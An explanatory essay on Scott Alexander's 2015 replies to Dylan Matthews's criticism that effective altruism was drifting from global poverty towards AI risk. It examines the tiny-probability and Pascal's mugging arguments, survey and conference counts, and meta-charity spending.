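# Scott Alexander's 2015 Reply to Dylan Matthews on Effective Altruism and AI Risk

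## The 2015 conference and Matthews's criticism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. In August 2015 Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who liked the movement, attended one of its conferences and wrote that it was drifting away from the world's poor and towards the fear of an AI catastrophe. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, replied on two consecutive days. He disputed Matthews's arithmetic in the first reply and his claim that the movement was drifting in the second.

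### The movement in 2015

Effective altruism had two starting points. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, both hedge-fund analysts, set up GiveWell to research charities in depth and recommend the few that did the most good per dollar. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities.

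HuffPost's preview of the conference, *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*, describes what effective altruism had grown into. GiveWell had moved $28 million to its recommended charities in the previous year. Its researchers rated bed nets, which protect sleepers from malarial mosquitoes, a great investment and microloans a much worse one. A careers group called 80,000 Hours (roughly the number of hours in a working life) encouraged some young people to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. Matt Wage, the standard example, turned down a postgraduate opportunity at Oxford for a trading job on Wall Street and gave away over $100,000 in the first year, about half of his pre-tax income. One analyst had calculated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for every $3,340 it received, so donating that amount entirely to the foundation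 would save about 30 children.

Animal welfare was the other established concern. Americans kill more than nine billion farm animals a year for food, nearly all of them from factory farms, and campaigns on their behalf receive little money. Effective altruists call a broad problem like this, or like global poverty, a "cause area", and they compare cause areas as well as the charities within them. A careful donor might ask which malaria charity wastes the least, but an effective altruist also asks whether malaria was the right problem to pick.

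The question of how to do the most good led some effective altruists to AI. They usually compared options by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. By this measure, existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future potential, rank very high because the loss includes everyone who might have lived afterwards. Concern about AI risk, the possibility that AI systems more capable than people could cause a catastrophe, also had some well-known advocates by 2015. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence*, a book about what might happen if machines reached human-level intelligence. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell had drafted an open letter on making AI beneficial, which hundreds of scientists signed, and in January Elon Musk gave $10 million to start research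 on that goal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity working on the mathematics of making smarter-than-human AI safe, described its connection to the movement in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015). Its researchers chose their work much as other effective altruists did, by looking for important, tractable problems that few people were working on, and they thought catastrophe was likely if nobody acted to prevent it. Some people were also involved in both AI risk and other effective altruist work. Ord, of Giving What We Can, also studied existential risk, and MIRI's executive director had left in June to investigate nutrition science and other topics for the Open Philanthropy Project, a GiveWell offshoot. Two staff members at the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford made a more cautious case in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They called the danger speculative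 but thought it sensible for some people to start on the problem early, because governments adapt more slowly than technology changes.

### EA Global at Google

EA Global is the movement's conference series. In 2015 it visited three cities, and the Oxford meeting had the head of a charity for poor women among its speakers, as the Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* records. Melbourne hosted another. The one that worried Matthews took place at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. Tyler Alterman, who ran the series, told HuffPost that Google probably had more effective altruists than any other company. (It was an odd place for Musk to speak, given that he had told his biographer he feared Google's own chief executive might build something evil by accident.)

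*EA Global Videos* (2015), by jefftk (Jeff Kaufman, one of the speakers on poverty), lists sessions on a wide range of topics. Michael Faye spoke for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people in Africa, and Nick Cooney spoke for the Humane League, which campaigns for farm animals. Bostrom gave a talk titled "Astronomical Stakes". Jacquelline Fuller, the head of Google's charitable arm, then spoke on the future of philanthropy. After her talk, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute moderated a panel on superintelligence with Bostrom, Russell, Musk and Nate Soares of MIRI. The organisers scheduled no other sessions at the same time as the panel, and people had to stand even in the overflow room.

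Matthews attended the conference as a reporter and also spoke on a panel about the media. In his 2026 essay *The AI people have been right a lot*, which also takes back his dismissal of AI, he recalls thinking of effective altruists as "the bednets and cage-free commitments people". He knew that some of them worried about AI, but he was surprised that most of the people he talked to that weekend wanted to talk about it.

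### The article and the replies

Matthews's Vox article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), begins by praising effective altruism as "a powerful idea, and one that has already saved lives". He credits GiveWell with pushing philanthropy towards evidence and away from whim, and the movement with taking the suffering of farm animals seriously without the posturing he associates with the animal rights group PETA. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's 11 August summary of the article, *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015), lists the Humane League's work among the things that gave Matthews hope.

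Matthews was sympathetic to the movement he criticised. He had known it since 2013, by his later account in *How effective altruism went from a niche movement*, and had written about earning to give for the Washington Post. Even the people he annoyed considered him part of the movement. Ryan Carey, who edited its handbook that year, credited Matthews with about half of his favourite journalism on the subject, and Alexander placed him "firmly underneath the effective-altruist tent".

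Carey answered first, in *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, which Alexander mentions in his opening post. Alexander was a doctor training in psychiatry who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. He had an essay on efficient charity in *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (Carey, 2015), and he gave less than a third of his own donations to work on AI. His two direct replies were *Stop Adding Zeroes* (12 August) and *Figure/Ground Illusions* (13 August 2015). He returned to the dispute later that month in a post about overconfidence. MIRI published its answer on 28 August, the day the Oxford conference opened.

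Matthews made several independent complaints, and the one that drew the most replies concerns probability. People at the conference kept telling him that even a minute chance of averting an AI catastrophe was worth more than any amount of poverty relief, because the future could hold so many people. Matthews thought this reasoning would justify almost anything. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reprints a passage in which he imagines a wizard who demands $10 for a spell to stop humanity's imminent extinction. Anyone who follows the reasoning has to pay, however little they believe the wizard. Philosophers use the name Pascal's mugging for this puzzle, in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration. Matthews added that the probabilities in the AI case are "literally just made up", so nobody can tell a brilliant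 donation from a worthless one.

*A response to Matthews on AI risk* also lists Matthews's doubts about the case for AI risk itself. He was unsure whether human-level AI is possible, and whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. He wondered if such systems might work as tools with no aims of their own, and asked what it would mean for a machine to be "friendly". He also pointed out that the argument counts people who do not yet exist as equal to people alive now, which not everyone accepts.

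Matthews also claimed that AI was drawing the movement's attention away from global poverty. At first, he wrote, the movement "was mostly about fighting global poverty", but it was increasingly about funding computer science. Alexander's second post, *Figure/Ground Illusions*, quotes the lines that bothered him most: that existential risk "dominated" the conference, and that the "most concerning" thing was how vehemently people worried about AI put their cause above all others. Several attendees told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to AI. The phrase caught on, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's staff disowned it in *Effective altruism is a big tent*.

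Matthews thought he could see why this had happened. Effective altruists in 2015 were, in Vox's description, "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers", and he argued that their priorities had come to reflect their own class position and interests. The computer science majors had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was to do computer science. (In *Stop Adding Zeroes* Alexander has Matthews calling effective altruists "white male autistic nerds", in quotation marks. It is safer to treat those words as Alexander's rendering than as Matthews's own.)

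Matthews also suspected that work on AI safety might backfire. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* quotes him as saying that he could imagine hardly any remedy except more AI research, which could bring the feared catastrophe closer.

### Spending on the movement itself

Matthews's last complaint did not depend on AI. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's summary, other attendees were urging people to give to effective altruist groups and work for them. The movement calls such a group a "meta-charity", meaning that it raises money or recruits people for other charities instead of helping anyone directly. Matthews wrote that "ultimately you have to stop being meta", a line Ball also reprinted. A movement that never stops may become very good at expanding without doing much to help anyone.

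The case for meta-charity is that if a dollar given to Giving What We Can brings in several dollars for the Against Malaria Foundation, it buys more nets than a dollar sent to the foundation directly. Alterman took this view before the conference, telling HuffPost that recruiting talented people could be among the most effective things anyone does. He gave that as his reason for inviting someone who had written a book on personal charisma. The jefftk list has sessions on developing the movement and on running a local chapter.

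Some insiders shared the worry. *EA risks falling into a meta trap*, a post on the movement's online forum by a donor to meta-charity, quotes Matthews and examines where the danger lies. Its main example is a plan to pay someone to find mentors, who will advise new university chapters, which will recruit students, who will take well-paid jobs and donate to GiveWell's charities. The donor had funded a version of this plan. Any step can fail. If each of five steps has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the whole plan works about a third of the time, and when it does work it has to bring in slightly more than three dollars for each dollar spent just to match a direct gift.

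That is a reason for care with the sums, and I doubt anyone in the dispute would have denied it.

 The post itself grants that such a plan may still have a high expected value once a donor has allowed for the weak links.

The other argument in *EA risks falling into a meta trap* is stronger. The author describes a joke from his student days about a "Club Club", whose only activity was recruiting members for Club Club. If chapters teach students that founding chapters is the best thing to do, the students found more chapters, and the money never gets spent on malaria nets. This can happen even if no donor miscalculates. The post also quotes a related point from Kaufman's talk at the conference, that a movement organised entirely around growth will not manage to switch to helping people later. Kaufman tried to divide his own efforts evenly between growth and direct help, and the post's author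 was aiming for the same split in his donations.

Stefan Schubert disagreed in the comments. He argued that people are biased against indirect work because its results are harder to see, and that much of the progress since the Scientific Revolution came from people who improved how others produced food instead of growing it themselves. Everyone agrees that recruitment must stop at some point, but the question was how much to do while the movement was young and an early recruit had years to bring in others. The author replied that whatever might be true of people in general, the effective altruists he met were far more excited about meta-charity than about GiveWell's top charities.

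Neither of them had figures for what the movement spent on itself, and Schubert said they should try to get more data. The available evidence suggests that Matthews had identified a temptation more than something already happening in 2015. GiveWell's $28 million went to the charities it recommended, and GiveWell had put little effort into marketing. It credited its growth mostly to the quality of its research. The post's author did not think the movement had fallen into the trap yet, but he wondered whether the newcomers EA Global attracted would have enough counterfactual impact (the difference they made compared with what would have happened without them) to justify the conference's considerable cost.

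## The argument from tiny probabilities

Matthews's complaint about made-up probabilities starts from a calculation in Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom estimated that a future in which people travel between solar systems and run human minds on computers could hold 10^52 lives of a hundred years each (10^52 is a 1 followed by 52 zeros). He then gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He next supposed that somebody lowers the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. Multiplying 10^50 by 10^-20 gives 10^30 expected lives.

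Bostrom printed a different answer, writing that the tiny reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10^20 lives. A reader who could not reproduce this asked for help on the effective altruism forum, in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and the replies confirmed the reader's arithmetic. Bostrom's figure was too low by a factor of ten billion. Matthews then misstated Bostrom's comparison. In the sentence that Philanthropy Daily (2015) reprinted, he wrote that the reduction saves "100 billion more lives" than preventing the genocide of a billion people, where Bostrom had written a hundred billion *times* as much.

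Poverty relief still comes out behind on all three answers. But when an answer can vary by a factor of 10^19 without changing the advice, checking the inputs begins to seem pointless, which is close to what bothered Matthews.

### Matthews's two donations

Matthews imagined giving $1,000 to MIRI. The gift might lower the chance of AI killing everyone by 10^-17. With 10^52 lives at stake, that would save 10^35 lives in expectation, making the gift a brilliant use of money. Or it might lower the chance by only 10^-65, saving a ten-trillionth of one life in expectation. Matthews thought the argument works only if somebody can tell which figure is right.

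Matthews's smaller number works out to 10^-65, since he multiplies it by 10^52 and gets 10^-13. Alexander gave it as 10^-66 in his reply and 10^-67 in a later post, but the difference affects only a joke.

Matthews connected this with Pascal's mugging and credited the puzzle to Bostrom. In Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger, rather than a wizard, keeps raising the repayment he promises until it outweighs Pascal's doubts. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Carey pointed out that the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who had presented it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. MIRI had rejected that kind of argument for its own work years earlier.

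Alexander agreed that the reasoning was shaky and wrote that the AI risk movement "neither depends on it nor uses it very often". That may well have been true of the organisations, but Matthews was reporting conversations. The extracts that Ball reprinted include the reply Matthews kept hearing, which used the 10^52 figure, and another attendee confirmed under Carey's post that people at the conference had argued this way.

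### "Stop Adding Zeroes"

Alexander argued that the smaller number could not be right, because "nothing is ever 10^-66 and you should never use that number". *Stop Adding Zeroes* illustrates how small this is with an event of about that probability. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous superintelligence when a tornado sucks him into the air (10^-12 in any given second). A meteorite hits him (10^-16), and a terrorist bomb destroys the building he lands on (10^-15). A newspaper blows over his corpse, reporting that Trump and Sanders ran against each other for president (10^-4) and tied (10^-2). It also lists the winning lottery numbers, which match the researcher's ticket, and he had won the week before as well (10^-16 for both wins).

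The exponents add up to 65, so anyone who gives a MIRI donation a 10^-66 chance of working is saying that this story is ten times more likely. On Matthews's actual figure, the two are equally likely. Trump won his party's nomination the next year and Sanders came second in the other party's race, so one in 10,000 for that contest looks much too low. Correcting it would not matter for a probability this small, but the estimate is a minor example of the mistake Alexander was warning against.

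His more serious example compared a doctor's work with a doctor's donations. 80,000 Hours had estimated that an average doctor gains patients four QALYs a year (a QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life in full health). The same doctor earns about $150,000, and donating a tenth of that to a charity GiveWell recommends could buy 300 QALYs. The estimate of four is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 75 before the doctor's work did as much good as the donation. Alexander thought Bostrom's argument was robust in the same way, because only an unbelievable number would change its conclusion.

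Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites GiveWell's 2021 estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life, so $1,000 saves a fifth of a life on average. With 10^50 expected future lives at stake, a $1,000 gift to MIRI saves more lives in expectation if it cuts existential risk by more than 2 × 10^-51. Alexander was right that a sceptic has to assume an absurdly small figure to avoid this conclusion.

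The safety margin comes entirely from the size of the imagined future, though, not from MIRI. Bostrom's paper also describes a smaller future, in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, or 10^16 lives in total. In that scenario, the 10^-17 probability that Matthews called brilliant saves a tenth of a life, half of what the bed nets save. Nobody could be wrong about doctors by anything close to 10^36, the factor between 10^16 and 10^52.

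Alexander's last argument concerned asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact quite well, and it is far above 10^-66. The reasoning about future lives applies to asteroids just as it does to AI, so a sceptic about AI still has to explain why asteroids shouldn't take priority over malaria. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects existential risk as a category. Thorstad cites an estimate by MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids cost fourteen cents for each life saved in expectation. But people know roughly how often asteroids hit and what a telescope can find, and in 2015 they had no comparable knowledge of what MIRI's research would achieve.

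### The campaign volunteer

Carey thought the whole discussion of tiny numbers was unnecessary. Matthews had given reasons to be unsure about AI, and in Carey's view someone who is merely unsure should guess a probability nearer 50 per cent than 10^-50, because guessing so low confuses deep uncertainty with scepticism.

He borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. The chance that one volunteer on a US presidential campaign swings the result is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. The benefit would be very large, and nobody calls volunteers the victims of a mugging. Carey thought it would take a lot of argument to show that every proposal for reducing AI risk had a much worse chance than that.

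The comparison shows that a small chance of a large effect can be an ordinary reason to act. It is less useful for estimating that chance. Wiblin could start from vote totals and the number of active campaigners, and he had many past elections to draw on. Carey was also comparing one person's effort with whole proposals for making AI safe, whereas Matthews had asked about a single $1,000 cheque.

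A commenter under Carey's post defended Matthews, arguing that no sensible person gives a $1,000 donation a 25 per cent chance of saving the world, so 50 per cent is not a useful guide. The commenter thought the honest approach was to spread belief over the range of possible effects, but said nobody knows how low that range goes. If it goes low enough, current donations might do essentially nothing.

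Under expected value, though, the bottom of the range hardly matters. Suppose a donor gives an equal chance to each power of ten from 10^-17 down to 10^-65. The average of these 49 probabilities is about 2 × 10^-19, and nearly all of it comes from the largest one or two. Multiplied by 10^52, that is still about 2 × 10^33 lives. Stretching the range down to 10^-650 would divide the answer by only about 13.

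The donor therefore needs some reason to take the top of the range seriously, but not, as Matthews believed, the ability to tell 10^-17 from 10^-65. Giving 49 numbers equal chances assigns 10^-17 a 2 per cent chance without any evidence. The commenter also mentioned that safety research might speed up the catastrophe. If the donor spread belief just as evenly over harmful effects, the expected value would be zero.

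### The post on overconfidence

Later in August, Alexander gave a more general argument against assigning very small probabilities. The Global Priorities Project, an effective altruist research group, had published a calculator for deciding how much to worry about AI. Users had to pick the chance of dangerous superintelligence within a century from a menu whose lowest option was 0.01 per cent. People complained that they wanted to pick one in a million. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less".

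Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that hardly anyone can be that sure of anything difficult. Psychologists test calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, by asking people trivia questions and recording their confidence in each answer. According to Alexander, people who say they are 99 per cent sure are wrong about 20 per cent of the time, and people who allow only a one-in-a-million chance of error are wrong 5 per cent of the time. A forecaster calibrated at one in a million could fill 27 books the length of *War and Peace* with predictions about technology as hard as this one and make at most one mistake.

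The evidence behind this is real, though Alexander simplified it. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes experiments that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1977. People who said they were 100 per cent sure were right only 70 to 85 per cent of the time, so the error rate of about 20 per cent applies to complete certainty, not specifically to 99 per cent confidence. The psychologists worried that their subjects might have misunderstood probabilities, so they ran another experiment using odds, which let people make claims as extreme as a million to one. They showed people more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and asked for the odds that their answers were correct.

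Each of these questions had two possible answers, and Alexander conceded that this matters. Anyone can put the chance that a particular lottery ticket will win at one in a million, because there is a good model of how lotteries work. He argued similarly that very few of the ways a universe could be arranged include a mechanism for judging souls and a place to punish them, so the starting probability of Hell isn't 50% just because it either exists or doesn't. With these examples, he retracted much of his claim that "nothing is ever 10^-66". But he still insisted that the model itself might be wrong. Some bankers had built a trading strategy that supposedly had a 1 in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year, and it missed them the next year, in the 2007 financial crisis.

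Alexander suggested checking a tiny estimate by looking for one route by which the event could happen. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that genetic engineering produces people far cleverer than anyone now alive, and a 1 per cent chance that they then invent human-level AI within the century. This route alone has a one in 10,000 chance, so anyone who says one in a million has implicitly rejected at least one of those estimates.

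Alexander relied on experts to estimate the size of the risk. He reports that in a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, a sample of the most-cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a better than 70 per cent chance within a century. They put the chance of superintelligence after that at 50 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 per cent. Multiplying the three figures gives 3.5 per cent. However, Alexander describes the 10 per cent as conditional on human-level AI, not on superintelligence. If so, the 50 per cent should be left out of the calculation, and the risk is 7 per cent.

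More recent figures from people in the field are often higher. In Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan reports asking people who work in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within a decade. They gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. Brennan notes that people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take such jobs, and Brennan's own guess was about 1 per cent. But even 1 per cent is an everyday probability, roughly the chance of having red hair.

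### From the risk to the donation

All of this evidence concerns how likely an AI catastrophe is, but Matthews had asked what $1,000 would do about it. Alexander confused the two questions when he cited the 10^-67 figure in a post about whether superintelligence would arrive. One of Brennan's readers, who works in AI safety, pointed out that the risk may be far from tiny while a typical person's influence on it is tiny.

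An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the step in between. Take Alexander's 3.5 per cent as the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Assume that $1 billion of safety work has a 1 per cent chance of averting it, and that $1,000 buys a millionth of what $1 billion buys. The donation then cuts the risk by

0.035 × 0.01 × 0.000001 = 3.5 × 10^-10.

With 8 billion people alive, that is about 2.8 lives. The bed nets save 0.2 lives, so the AI donation does fourteen times as much good, even without counting future people. The probability is also 35 million times the larger of Matthews's two figures.

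If the billion dollars has a 0.01 per cent chance of working instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the donation saves 0.028 lives, about a seventh of what the nets save. The two options are equal at a chance of roughly 0.07 per cent. Neither of Alexander's posts helps a donor tell whether the chance is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent, so a much smaller and more reasonable version of Matthews's objection still holds. The calculation also overstates the benefit of the AI donation, because the 3.5 per cent covers a century and many of the people now alive would die of something else first.

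Greaves and MacAskill think it plausible that $1 billion, carefully spent, would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At that lower bound, $1,000 would save an expected 0.08 living people, again fewer than if it were spent on nets.

Counting future generations can reverse this, and how far depends on how long humanity survives after averting a catastrophe. Bostrom's modest scenario counts all 10^16 future lives as saved once that happens. Thorstad objects that humanity faces the risk of extinction again every century. To have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to get the risk below about two in a million per century, and many of the people most worried about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. If the risk stayed at 20 per cent, averting one catastrophe would add an average of only four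 centuries (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ...). At ten billion lives per century, that is 40 billion lives, far short of 10^16.

| Chance that $1 billion averts the catastrophe | Lives saved by $1,000, living people only | Adding later people, with a 20% risk every century | Adding 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8 | about 17 | 3.5 million |
| 0.01% | 0.028 | about 0.17 | 35,000 |

In the bottom row, the donation to AI safety is either slightly worse than bed nets or 175,000 times better, depending on what happens to the risk after this century. Thorstad found a similar effect in a published model of spending against engineered diseases. In that model's most favourable version, saving a year of life cost between $0.125 and $5. After he added a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century, the cost rose to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

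### How small is too small

The large numbers return if we suppose that the danger is temporary. On this view, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will fall within a few centuries and stay very low for perhaps a million years or more. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that we don't have to think this is likely, because even a 1 per cent chance of it leaves an enormous expected value.

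Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and would happily give it a probability below 10^-100. Countless detailed stories can be told about the far future, and most of them exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. Evidence is needed to justify giving a 1 per cent probability to a story that combines high risk now, a steep fall in risk and a million safe years.

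This applies Alexander's own argument about Hell to a claim that his side needs. Chappell replied that people differ about which claims are initially implausible, and that Thorstad could not just assume his own starting point was the justified one. That seems fair, but it means the 1 per cent only reflects what Chappell finds plausible. Survey evidence supports a probability of a few per cent for an AI catastrophe, but it does not cover the million years afterwards.

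Some philosophers would accept the gamble even at minute probabilities. In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) imagines a choice between spending $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain and spending it on research with perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He defines fanaticism as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call much the same view recklessness and make it one of the three options in a trilemma.

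Wilkinson admits that he finds fanaticism counterintuitive, but he argues that rejecting it is worse. Most people would trade a guaranteed benefit for a slightly lower chance of a vastly larger one. After enough of these trades, they would have only a tiny chance of an astronomical prize, so anyone who refuses to end there must turn down one of the attractive trades. Wilkinson also distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance.

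A donor who still wants to refuse the mugger can ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. Thorstad lists a few proposed thresholds: the Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 10^-5, the mathematician Émile Borel 10^-6, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10^-16. The probability for the illustrative $1,000 donation, 3.5 × 10^-10, is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's. Under Borel's threshold, a campaign volunteer would also ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the election.

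Greaves and MacAskill avoid the problem by asking what society as a whole should do. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. The probability they give for a billion dollars of spending, 1 in 100,000, is ten times larger. That probability becomes tiny only when someone divides the billion into a million donations and asks each donor to justify theirs alone.

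## Counting people, events and money

In *Figure/Ground Illusions*, Alexander answered the claim that AI risk was taking over the effective altruism movement. The title refers to pictures like the vase that can also be seen as two faces, depending on which part the viewer takes for the background. Alexander thought Matthews had misjudged the background. Almost every other charity ignores AI risk, so a movement that gives it a place beside malaria and factory farming can seem to care about little else. He compared this with "distress of the privileged", the idea from arguments about social justice that a group used to having things entirely its own way feels oppressed when it loses even a little.

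He offered himself as an example. When people asked whether they should donate to AI risk charities, he told them he honestly didn't know. But most people were sure the answer was no, so "I don't know" became a fringe position that he had to keep defending, and he came across as a partisan. He admitted that everyone may feel this way from the inside. (He imagined Ayatollah Khamenei wondering why people call him a fanatic when he gives Islam exactly equal time.)

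This explains how someone could wrongly think a cause was dominant, but a cause that really was dominant would give the same impression. Alexander needed counts to tell the two cases apart, and he gave several.

### The 2014 survey

Two of the counts come from a survey that volunteers ran between May and October 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, reports that 77 of 813 effective altruists had donated to MIRI and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation, the numbers Alexander used. The 813 include many people who gave nothing or skipped the question. Only 461 reported a donation above zero, so about one in six known donors gave to MIRI, compared with about one in ten of all 813. MIRI was the fourth most popular charity, behind three that GiveWell recommended and well ahead of any animal charity.

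(One figure in the survey report must be wrong. It has 213 people giving to at least one charity, 95 of them to two or more and only six to five or more, with seven charities as the most for anyone. Those people could have supported at most 512 charities between them, counting repeats, but the totals for the individual charities add up to 764.)

The survey also asked which causes people supported. Poverty came first with 579 supporters and AI risk fifth of ten with 332, as Alexander wrote. He also noted that other existential risks came seventh and other concerns about the far future came last. Counting these three related causes separately makes support for each look small, though. Hurford and colleagues combined them and found that 441 people, or 54 per cent, supported at least one, compared with 71 per cent for poverty. AI risk alone had more supporters than animal welfare, which had 296.

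Respondents could tick as many causes as they liked and did not rank them. Someone who approved of bed nets but thought AI risk was a thousand times more important would have added one to the total for each cause. Matthews was complaining about people with roughly that view, and the survey results could not distinguish them from anyone else who ticked both causes.

Alexander thought the survey "massively overestimates" concern about AI, because the sites that publicised it were mainly those interested in AI. The largest group of respondents, 288 people, did come through LessWrong, a rationality forum where many people worried about AI. In this group, 45.5 per cent supported work on existential risk, compared with 40 per cent of those who came through the movement's Facebook group and 33.9 per cent of those the organisers contacted personally. If the LessWrong group had supported it at the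 same rate as the personal contacts, existential risk would have lost about 33 supporters, or four percentage points of the whole sample, which is not a massive difference.

The people missing from the survey may matter more. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism did not circulate it, and only 72 respondents said they gave at least a tenth of their income, although Giving What We Can alone had 644 members. Giving What We Can recommended only poverty charities, so Alexander was probably right about the direction of the survey's error.

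The survey's age is a bigger problem for his argument. It covered donations from 2013 and opinions from 2014, before the open letter on AI and Musk's $10 million donation in January 2015. It therefore couldn't show whether the movement had turned sharply towards AI in the year before the conference.

### The programme and the corridors

Alexander next counted events in the conference programmes. Of about thirty in Mountain View, he found one on AI and two more on existential risk in general. The jefftk list of 31 sessions matches this count, with the superintelligence panel, Bostrom's talk, and a session on how to make a difference in existential risk. In Melbourne, Alexander found one item on AI or existential risk, the same number as on Christianity and effective altruism.

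Counted the same way, though, global poverty and animal advocacy each had one session in Mountain View. Poverty also came up under other titles. Fuller directed $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy, and GiveWell and GiveDirectly gave updates on their work in the same session as MIRI. Most of the other sessions were about the movement itself, including its careers, chapters, funding and media relations. If one subject dominated the programme, it was effective altruism, which fits Matthews's complaint about meta-charity better than his complaint about AI.

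A count of sessions also gives a talk in a side room the same weight as a panel that featured Elon Musk and had nothing scheduled against it. Alexander had heard about the panel's special billing and attributed it to Musk's fame. He may well be right about the organisers' reasons, but the audience still spent the hour on AI.

Most of what troubled Matthews happened in conversations, which nobody counted. Alexander said he hadn't been at the conference. Matthews had, but a reporter who seems interested in AI will hear more about it, and the "multiple attendees" he cited could be three people or thirty.

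Supporters of other causes had grievances that would not show up in the conference programme. In a forum discussion headed *Has their been an evaluation of the impact of EA Global yet?*, a member who had watched the livestream wrote that some animal advocates felt snubbed. The organisers had promised vegan food until the day before, then served some meat, and they had held the conference on the same weekend as an annual animal rights conference. The member had heard rumours that a few newer animal advocates left the movement over it. This account is second-hand, and its writer thought the conference did more good than harm, but it fits Matthews's impression that some causes counted for less that weekend.

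### The world's money and the movement's money

Alexander compared the roughly $50 billion a year that went to global poverty with the less than $5 million a year that, by his own estimate, went to AI risk. UNICEF and the World Bank employed tens of thousands of people, while he bet that over a tenth of the world's AI risk researchers had been to a friend's weekly dinner party, where the table had room for six. Alexander thought that somebody who says "give to AI" at a conference may therefore only mean that AI should get more than one ten-thousandth of the money.

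He gave no source for either figure, and $5 million looks low for a year in which Musk had given $10 million, unless that gift was meant to last several years. But even at $15 million, AI risk would have received only about $1 for every $3,300 that went to poverty.

The ratio describes the whole world's spending, but Matthews was writing about one movement. The survey's respondents gave $5.23 million in 2013. Suppose they had given all of it to poverty charities and then switched it all to AI. The world's spending on poverty would have fallen by about one part in ten thousand, and spending on AI risk would have more than doubled. AI would also have become the movement's only cause, even if every donor had been making Alexander's argument correctly.

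### Whether the share was rising

A commenter called Jiro made a simpler objection under Alexander's post, that "taking over" describes a process, while Alexander had measured a level. If a quarter of doctors came to believe in homeopathy, people would say it was taking over medicine, even though three quarters still rejected it.

Alexander replied that the opposite was happening. He said existential risk had been part of the movement from the beginning, and around 2010 a large share of effective altruists had come from LessWrong. The movement had since recruited more widely, so he "would bet" that concern about AI and existential risk made up a shrinking share of it. He acknowledged that he had only impressions to go on, since there had been just one survey, but he thought his were better than Matthews's.

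Another commenter, Carl Shulman, supported him on the history. Ord had written a paper with Future of Humanity Institute researchers in 2008, the year before Giving What We Can began. But Shulman thought there had been a slight recent shift towards AI. The Open Philanthropy Project had just put $1 million into the research programme that Musk was funding, its first grant for AI. It had given $25 million to GiveDirectly the week before, and it ranked biosecurity above AI among the catastrophic risks. Shulman also saw more interest in catastrophic risks around the Centre for Effective Altruism. All of this fits Jiro's distinction between level and trend, since support for AI work was low but rising.

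A commenter on Carey's reply to Matthews went much further, writing that the movement increasingly marginalised global poverty. The commenter thought the movement often featured poverty in its publicity to attract people who could then be steered towards existential risk or meta-charity. The commenter leaned towards poverty as a cause and had missed the conference because of a visa problem. They declined to name the organisations involved, so nobody could check the accusation. If it was true, a count of public recommendations would overstate how much the movement's insiders cared about poverty. Alexander had written in *Stop Adding Zeroes* that existential risk was not the movement's most useful public face, and that even Yudkowsky agreed.

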